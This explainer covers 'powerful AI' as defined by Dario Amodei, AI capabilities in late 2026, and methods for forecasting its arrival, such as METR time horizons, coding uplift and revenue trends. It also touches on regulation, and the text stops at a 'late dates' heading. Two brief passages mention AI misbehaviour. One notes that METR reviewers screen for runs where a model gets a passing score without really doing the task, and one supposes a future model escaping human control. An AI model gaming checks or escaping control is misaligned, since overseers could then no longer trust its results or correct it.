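# Near-term powerful AI: when it may arrive and whether to regulate on evidence or in advance

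## What is powerful AI, and what is in dispute?

Powerful AI is a term for artificial intelligence that would outperform the best human experts in most fields, work alone for days or weeks at a time, and run in millions of copies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the idea in a 2024 essay. No publicly known system meets the description as of December 2026. Some developers and forecasters expect one within one to three years, while others expect it to take decades. People also disagree about whether governments should regulate in advance or wait for evidence of danger.

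### Amodei's definition

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to carry out tasks. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the possible benefits of AI, Amodei guessed that powerful AI would be much like these models and listed the properties it would have. He repeated the list almost unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks.

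For expertise, Amodei sets the bar above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Such a system could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. So that it can do more than answer questions, he also gives it every interface available to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It could then order materials, direct experiments or give instructions to people, all with more skill than the most capable humans. This last condition makes the definition considerably more demanding, because it excludes a system that is brilliant at theory but manages a laboratory badly.

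Powerful AI would also work autonomously. A user could give it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it would do the task as a smart employee would, asking questions when necessary. It would have no body of its own, but it could control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory design new ones.

The remaining properties concern number and speed. Training a model takes a very large number of chips, which the developer can then use to run many copies of the model. Amodei puts the number of copies in the millions, which matches the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when waiting for slow software or the physical world. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as ten million people. The copies could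 work on unrelated problems or collaborate, perhaps with extra training for particular roles. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

A more common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Definitions differ, and Amodei dislikes the term. Arena Magazine attributes his preference to AGI's "sci-fi baggage and hype", and adds that his own definition will sound very much like science fiction to almost everyone outside the AI community. That seems right, but the two terms also mark different thresholds. An AI that did most office jobs about as well as a competent employee would count as AGI on the usual definition. It would fall short of powerful AI if the best people in each field could still outdo it, or if it cost so much to run that only a few hundred copies could work at once. Two people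 may therefore not disagree when one gives a date for AGI and the other gives a later date for powerful AI.

Beating experts in a single field is a much weaker achievement than either. Chess programs have beaten expert players since the 1990s, but they can only play chess.

The definition also leaves open how quickly the world would change once such a system existed. Amodei finds it equally implausible that superior intelligence would transform everything within days and that it would add very little. He borrows from economics the idea that more of one input helps little when another is scarce. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from a cleverer biologist. Missing data can also be a limit, as in particle physics, where there are already more theories than experiments can choose between. Other limits include chaotic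 systems, the laws of physics, and human arrangements such as the legal requirements on clinical trials. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, so the cures and economic upheaval that people associate with powerful AI may come later than the AI itself.

### Some technical terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model. Companies pay for chips, data centers and electricity to supply it. Researchers have found that models improve by a fairly predictable amount as developers add compute and training tasks. These patterns are called scaling laws, and Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document them. The laws are based on past data, and Amodei grants that the trend may not continue.

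A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the end of 2026. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, to complete a task in steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that this loop had already started at Anthropic and might be only one to two years from the point where one generation of models builds the next without people. The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, has since tried to measure the effect, and its November 2026 study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable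 Tasks* (2026).

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has gone furthest in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

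The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. This check shows that a proof is valid, but someone still has to make sure that it proves the intended statement. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, did both within a day. According to their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools matched its conclusion against the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

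Alpöge guided much of the work. He had Claude start in an easier setting, then moved the work to another where he thought two ideas could be combined (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have no explanation they can read. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

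People played a smaller part in a second result, which Anthropic posted on December 2. It concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator maps at least one line onto itself or to zero, which lets mathematicians break complicated operators into simpler pieces. The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting that matters most to physics. Claude constructed a counterexample, an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except zero and the whole space.

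The paper is five pages long. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the argument on November 14, and Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation. Claude had already read a construction that OpenAI used in October for an easier, related question. Specialists had gone wrong on the problem before. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen withdrew a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, and Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the question for a wider class of spaces, posted another in 2023. The new proof has held up so far. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) put it through three checking programs and confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem.

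Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. This share is a poor measure of how hard the work is, however. METR instead estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and notes that, as of October, METR's list had no figure for any newer frontier model.

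METR has been running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had solved. METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests, though the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) reported that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 did substantially better than Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents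 results on the skills that matter for AI research.

The models' clearest weakness is work that calls for judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this weakness to how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets a reward for success, works well when a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or code. It is much harder to apply to a question like which research direction to pursue, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show.

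There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. One organization's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that a high benchmark score is not enough to show that a model could do a job.

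Models can already work for a long time with little help when the goal is clear. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Eleven days is within the range of days to weeks in Amodei's definition. But the goal was exact and Claude could use a computer to check each step, which is rarely true of an employee's work.

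Amodei sees similarly fast improvement in biology, finance and physics. Progress in the laboratory sciences takes longer to confirm, because animal experiments can take months and human trials can take years. Progress in mathematics and software may therefore be an early sign of what will happen in other fields, or these two may be unusually favorable cases. Much of the disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive is over how likely each possibility is.

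### The two disputes

People disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it could be as little as one to two years away, but could also take considerably longer. Others expect it to take decades. This is a factual question, and everyone will eventually know the answer.

People also disagree about what governments should do while this is uncertain. A surgical intervention is a rule that targets a specific, demonstrated risk with the least burden needed to deal with it. A pre-emptive intervention is one that a government makes before a risk has been demonstrated, because waiting might leave it too late to act. If tests showed that a model gave real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, a law requiring developers to block that kind of help would be surgical. A law limiting how quickly developers could make their models more capable, in case a future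 model escaped human control, would be pre-emptive.

Surgical and pre-emptive rules can each be strict or lenient. A surgical rule could carry prison sentences, and a pre-emptive one could require only that companies tell a regulator about a new model. Some rules fall between the two, such as a requirement that companies publish test results so that the government can find out whether a risk exists.

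How soon people expect powerful AI does not determine how much regulation they want now. Amodei, for example, thinks there is a very strong chance of powerful AI within the next few years, but he wants only limited rules until stronger evidence of danger appears, partly because regulation of a fast-changing technology so often backfires.

Someone can also reasonably doubt that powerful AI will arrive soon and still favor regulating now. A legislator might have no idea when it will arrive and put the chance of its coming within three years at one in ten. If she also believes that a competent regulator takes three years to set up and that some of the possible harms would be permanent, she has a reason to begin now. A colleague who shares her odds might still prefer to wait if he thinks that rules written today would target the wrong technology or that a new regulator would do more harm than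 good. They disagree about how the harm of acting too early compares with the harm of acting too late.

Dates do affect the choice in one way, because waiting for evidence is workable only if there is still enough time to pass and enforce a rule after the evidence arrives. The faster AI improves, the less time there is likely to be.

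## How do forecasters estimate when it will arrive?

To estimate when powerful AI will arrive, some forecasters choose something they can measure now, decide what value it would have at some milestone, and extend the trend until it reaches that value. They usually choose the length of task AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, or how much money the leading AI company makes. Others ask experts for dates and pool the answers.

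Forecasters usually extrapolate to the arrival of an automated coder, a milestone short of powerful AI. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters care about this milestone because a company that reached it could probably build better AI faster. They also have far more data on how well AI writes code than on how well it would run a laboratory. But an automated coder could be bad at biology, or at deciding which research to do, so powerful AI would probably come later.

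### Time horizons

METR introduced the best-known method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures what METR calls a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

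Next, METR has each AI model attempt each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model runs in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds back the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model got a passing score without really doing the task. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

The third step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the fit uses the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as

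`p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)`

where `p` is the chance of success, `T` is the human time for the task, `H` is the model's time horizon and `b` sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When `T` equals `H`, the chance is exactly 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and `b` is 0.86. It would then succeed on about 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, which forecasters also use, would be two hours.

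Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a trend. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line.

A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, but people often mistake it for the time the AI can run unattended. Claude worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days, but that does not give it a horizon of 11 days. The 50% success rate also does not apply evenly to every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

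#### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a target is

`t = D × log2(H*/H0)`

where `H0` is today's horizon, `H*` is the target and `D` is the doubling time. The logarithm counts how many doublings remain.

According to METR's latest update, from November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information). If a working week is 40 hours and an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 50-fold. That would take 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months, so the horizon would reach one working year in the summer of 2028.

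The estimate depends heavily on the doubling time, `D`. If `D` were half as long, the wait would be 10 months. If growth returned to its 2019 to 2025 average of a little less than two doublings a year, the wait would be about three years. Today's horizon, `H0`, matters less, because an error of a factor of two in it moves the date by only one doubling time.

Growth could also be faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes a fraction `r` of the time the last one took, the formula for `n` doublings becomes

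`t = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)`

With `r` at 0.9, the total wait cannot exceed ten times the first doubling time, however many doublings remain. If the first doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would therefore become infinite after 36 months. The table shows the wait in months for three targets, starting from a 40-hour horizon.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months | First doubling 3.6 months, each later one 10% shorter |
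|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| One working year | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 130 working years | 46 | 23 | 27 |

These figures use the 50% horizon. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability has to start from a shorter horizon. If that horizon were a fifth as long, as in the example above, each wait in the first column would be about eight months longer.

#### Which horizon would be enough?

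The targets in the table differ because forecasters disagree about what time horizon an automated coder would need. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, originally used time horizons to predict when such a coder would arrive. One of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, set the requirement at about 130 years. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years, then cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A reader with a background in physics, commenting on the group's site, suggested that a month at 80% might already be superhuman. Nobody can settle this from the benchmark alone, and the group later said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

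A requirement of 130 years makes more sense as an allowance for the difference between benchmark tasks and a job than as a literal length of work, since nobody works that long. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a computer can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.

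A related dispute is whether AI's horizon will grow faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo argues that if AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, which steady doubling can't achieve. In his simple model of why this might happen, an AI knows more than a person at the start of a problem but gains less from each extra hour of work. Suppose it starts 10 points ahead and the person gains one point an hour. If the AI gains half a point an hour, the person catches up after 20 hours. If it gains 0.9, the person needs 100 hours, and if it gains 0.99, the person needs 1,000. Small improvements in the AI thus produce larger and larger jumps in its horizon. Once it gains as much per hour as the person, the person never catches up, so its horizon is infinite.

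The physicist replied that any real system is finite, and that extra computation usually brings diminishing returns and then stops helping. Chess programs, for example, are far better than any human but do not solve infinitely long puzzles. He thought an AI needs a horizon only as long as the work one person could do in a career, which he put at around ten years of actual software engineering. Kokotajlo granted that straight lines were an oversimplification, but said that versions with curves led to the same conclusion. He also accepted that steady doubling and a lower target were reasonable assumptions.

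The two positions can give similar dates. In the table, steady doubling reaches a horizon of one working year in 20 months, and accelerating growth reaches 130 years in 27 months. The late dates come from combining steady doubling with a very high target. A forecaster who combines them needs a reason to think that AI with a horizon of, say, ten years still couldn't replace a company's engineers.

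#### How good are the measurements?

Long tasks are scarce because timing them takes so much skilled work. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours, and some of them may fail. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, but only 31 of the 228 took humans eight hours or more. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are estimates.

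This makes individual measurements very uncertain. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, horizons take 13 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

The trend is more certain than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which corresponds to only about four months in the formula. The analysis could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a more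 serious problem because it could make the doubling time itself wrong.

A second reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in time horizons in earlier years may therefore reflect how little models had to improve to cross this range. Outside it, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to the one METR assumes, so the finding is a weaker objection to extrapolating from today's horizon of a week.

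A larger objection is that METR's chart may overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If that ratio stayed constant, AI would reach any given horizon on real work five doublings, or about a year and a half, later than the chart implies. Naam thinks the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. In that case, the doubling time for real work is also longer, and the delay would keep increasing. Four months is a short period from which to estimate a trend, but the size of the gap is itself a good reason not to treat METR's figures as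 a measure of what AI can do in an office.

METR itself expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, though it has found similar exponential trends in other fields. The main argument for the method is that the alternatives have been worse. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the chart, reports that the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

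### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group tracks uplift minus 1, the part AI adds. It assumes this quantity doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

The calculation has the same form as before:

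`t = D × log2((U* − 1)/(U0 − 1))`

where `U0` is today's uplift and `U*` is the uplift of an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's estimates as an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The added part must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, counted from August 2026.

The level an automated coder must reach is easier to estimate for uplift than for time horizons. Forecasters who disagree about whether it needs a horizon of one year or 130 years might put its uplift at 20 or 32, and in the formula the higher figure adds less than four months. The group also expects uplift to grow at closer to a constant rate, so the argument about infinite horizons matters much less.

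Today's uplift is much harder to estimate. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. A METR study earlier in the year found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting uplift of 4 gives a wait of 13 months, and a starting uplift of 1.2 gives 33 months.

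Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, because they rarely do the same task both with and without it, and they have reasons to think highly of their own company's product. Lifland and colleagues accept that the reports are probably too high, but argue that they are still useful for measuring growth. The reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. If employees exaggerated that part by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would still be correct.

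That reply is correct but incomplete. Employees may exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI grows, and even a constant exaggeration would make the starting point wrong. The group partly allowed for both problems. It lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its release date. Kokotajlo then moved to 5 months in deference to colleagues who had the impression that progress was slower. The formula's inputs therefore combine survey data with personal judgment.

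### Revenue

Revenue is an appealing measure because customers are spending their own money. If AI could do most of a software engineer's work, companies would presumably pay a lot for it. A forecaster can therefore guess how much the leading AI company would earn at that point and estimate when its revenue will reach that level.

Suppose an automated coder would bring in ten times today's revenue. Revenue would reach that level in about 15 months if it grew sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it grew threefold. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expected growth to slow and used a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

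Their full method predicts revenue from AI capability rather than from the date. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Revenue at the leading company has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which had been climbing by about 15 points a year. This method lets the forecasters account for other changes. If companies built data centers more slowly, for example, the index would rise more slowly, and so would the predicted revenue.

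Revenue can rise or fall without any change in how capable a company's AI is. A company can earn more by raising its prices or by moving chips from research to serving customers, and it can earn less because a competitor cuts prices. A company that had an automated coder might also keep it for its own research, in which case the best AI would bring in no revenue for a while. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that revenue depends on more than capability and try to allow for this when choosing growth rates. They give revenue less weight than uplift, partly because it is less clear how much revenue an automated coder would bring in.

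They also found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue led to similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his uplift inputs. The agreement is also weaker evidence because the same run of unusually capable models in 2026 raised all three trends.

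### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The formulas so far leave out recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up AI research, the trends should steepen as AI gets better. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a computer simulation designed to include this effect. It covers the period up to an automated coder and what might follow.

The simulation tracks effective compute, which combines the computation used in a training run with improvements in software. If better algorithms let a company get the same result with half the computation, its effective compute has doubled. Computation grows as companies buy chips, and software improves as people and AI do research.

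The forecasters then estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, using three methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. With time horizons, for instance, a forecaster estimates how the horizon rises with effective compute and finds how much compute it would take to reach the target. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results.

The feedback comes from AI's contribution to research. As effective compute rises, the share of coding tasks AI can do grows along an S-shaped curve. This increases the total amount of coding work done, which speeds up software research and raises effective compute further. The benefit is limited because research also needs computation for experiments, which faster coding does not provide. In August the group added another delay to the simulation, the time a company needs to train a new model that uses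 a better algorithm. This made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely in the simulation.

An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher if a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding skill, it needs what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose the most informative experiments. The model assumes that research taste also improves with effective compute, at a rate the forecasters estimate. This assumption is probably the least certain part of the model, because METR found AI weakest at the kind of judgment needed to choose research directions.

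Nobody knows the right value for most of these inputs, so each forecaster gives a range. The computer draws a value from each range, simulates one possible future, and repeats this many times. If the automated coder arrives before 2030 in 70% of the simulations, the model's probability is 70%. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. Brendan Halstead thought 70% was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might have flaws nobody has noticed and a shortage of good training data could slow progress.

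These forecasts describe what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible and governments did not intervene to slow them down. A reader who expects strict regulation should therefore expect later dates, even if the model is right about the technology.

#### Updating the model on new evidence

In November 2026 the group changed its forecasts sharply, which shows how much a forecast can depend on one input. The input was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR added that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the past speed would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. At that speed, a year's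 worth of progress takes about seven months.

An acceleration of 1.7 means that progress as a whole is 1.7 times as fast. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less, because employees would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of the group's simulations had reached an acceleration of 1.7 by November. The group kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate and looked at when a superhuman AI researcher arrived in them. This is a standard way to update on evidence, but it works best when the model gave the evidence a fairly high probability. When so few simulations match, the model itself may be wrong, in which case the matching simulations are not a reliable guide either. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss several ways the model might have gone wrong,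 but they reach no firm conclusion.

They therefore also made some simpler estimates. One extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line. Another uses a graph from Anthropic that tracks how much of its research has been automated by AI. The simpler estimates generally gave later dates than the filtered model, some by a few months and others by more than a year, partly because most leave out further speedup from automation. All the group's forecasters still gave earlier dates than they had in August. When they also required the simulations to match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates became somewhat later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the typical rise in the simulations they had kept.

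Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. A range of 1.3 to 3 is also very wide. At the low end, AI would be helping research only modestly, and the group would have had much less reason to change its forecasts.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

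Asking experts avoids the need to choose one trend, because they can consider benchmarks, chip supply, the history of other technologies and anything else that seems relevant. But their answers depend heavily on the question.

The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is from October 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

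This gap makes little sense if the researchers had a settled view. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for tasks should, if anything, be later. The difference may have arisen because the researchers asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon or a judge may bring to mind difficulties that the word "task" does not. Because a change in wording moved the date by 69 years, neither date deserves much confidence.

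Survey designers can ask for the chance that something will happen within 20 years, or for the year by which it will have a 50% chance of happening. Both questions should measure the same belief, but answers to the first tend to imply later dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers one way and some the other, then combined the results so that neither wording alone would determine the outcome.

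Forecasts also depend on how the experts' answers are combined. Suppose three experts put the chance of powerful AI by 2030 at 80%, 10% and 5%. The average is 32% and the median is 10%. The average gives weight to the one expert who expects it soon, who may know something the others don't, while the median limits the effect of a single extreme answer. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves, which is closer to using the average. "The experts' median date" in a headline may therefore mean either the middle expert's date or the date when the averaged probability passes 50%, and these can be many years apart.

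Forecasting panels try to improve on surveys by choosing people with a good record and letting them revise their answers. Some use superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Organizers can score forecasters on questions that resolve quickly, commonly by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened gets 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% gets 0.49. Lower scores are better, and the best strategy is to report what one believes.

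A panel also needs a question with a clear answer, but that question can differ from what people want to know. When the forecasting site Metaculus asked when "weakly general" AI would arrive, its criteria included playing the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. This made the question easier to judge, but a forecaster could reasonably give a late date because they expected no company to bother training its best model on an old game.

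Defenders of surveys and panels can answer that disagreement among forecasters is informative. If experts give very different dates, or change them when the question is reworded, this suggests that the evidence does not settle the matter, which a single extrapolated curve can hide. Panels' past forecasts have also been scored for accuracy, although skill at predicting next year's benchmark results may not carry over to predicting a technology that has never existed.

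Even forecasters who prefer extrapolation give some weight to opinion. Some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research soon, and the AI Futures Project counted this as modest evidence for early dates, while noting that many others did not expect it. It argued that if nobody at these companies thought they could build an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that anyone would. The researchers' optimism is weaker evidence than their pessimism would be, because people who believe a technology is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

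## What dates do forecasters give, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasters who gave dates in 2026 disagree by more than twenty years. Members of the AI Futures Project see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive work before 2028. The median expert on a large panel expects a similar milestone in 2050. The two groups answered different questions, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. Over the past 18 months, AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected, but this is weaker evidence about when it will have broad expertise.

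### The early dates

A forecaster's median is the date by which they give an event a 50% chance. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. By the first quarter of 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Both therefore shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

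They also moved their dates by about a year and a half for "top-expert-dominating AI", their term for AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest of the group's milestones to powerful AI, although its definition doesn't include speed or the number of copies.

The forecasts changed little in August. Lifland and colleagues reported that Halstead, who was publishing a forecast with the group for the first time, put the chance of an automated coder arriving at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

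The large change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. All the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo's median has therefore moved by at least a year in under three months. The estimates behind this forecast vary more. In the update by Lifland and colleagues, the simulations that match METR's findings have a median of February 2027, while extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September of that year. Extrapolating from Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI raises their productivity gives mid-2028.

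Some people who took METR's report seriously did not go this far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later grew less comfortable with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that other forecasters are changing their dates too quickly.

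In January 2026, Amodei estimated that powerful AI could be one to two years away, arriving between January 2027 and January 2028. This is harder to compare with the other forecasts because he gave it as the early end of what he considered possible, not as a median. It would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction if powerful AI has not arrived by the start of 2028.

Anthropic's employees also expect rapid progress. In August 2026 the company put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults (PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026, a Korean summary of the results). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work in their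 own jobs by then. A Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar than powerful AI, because one discovery in one field would be enough.

### The late dates

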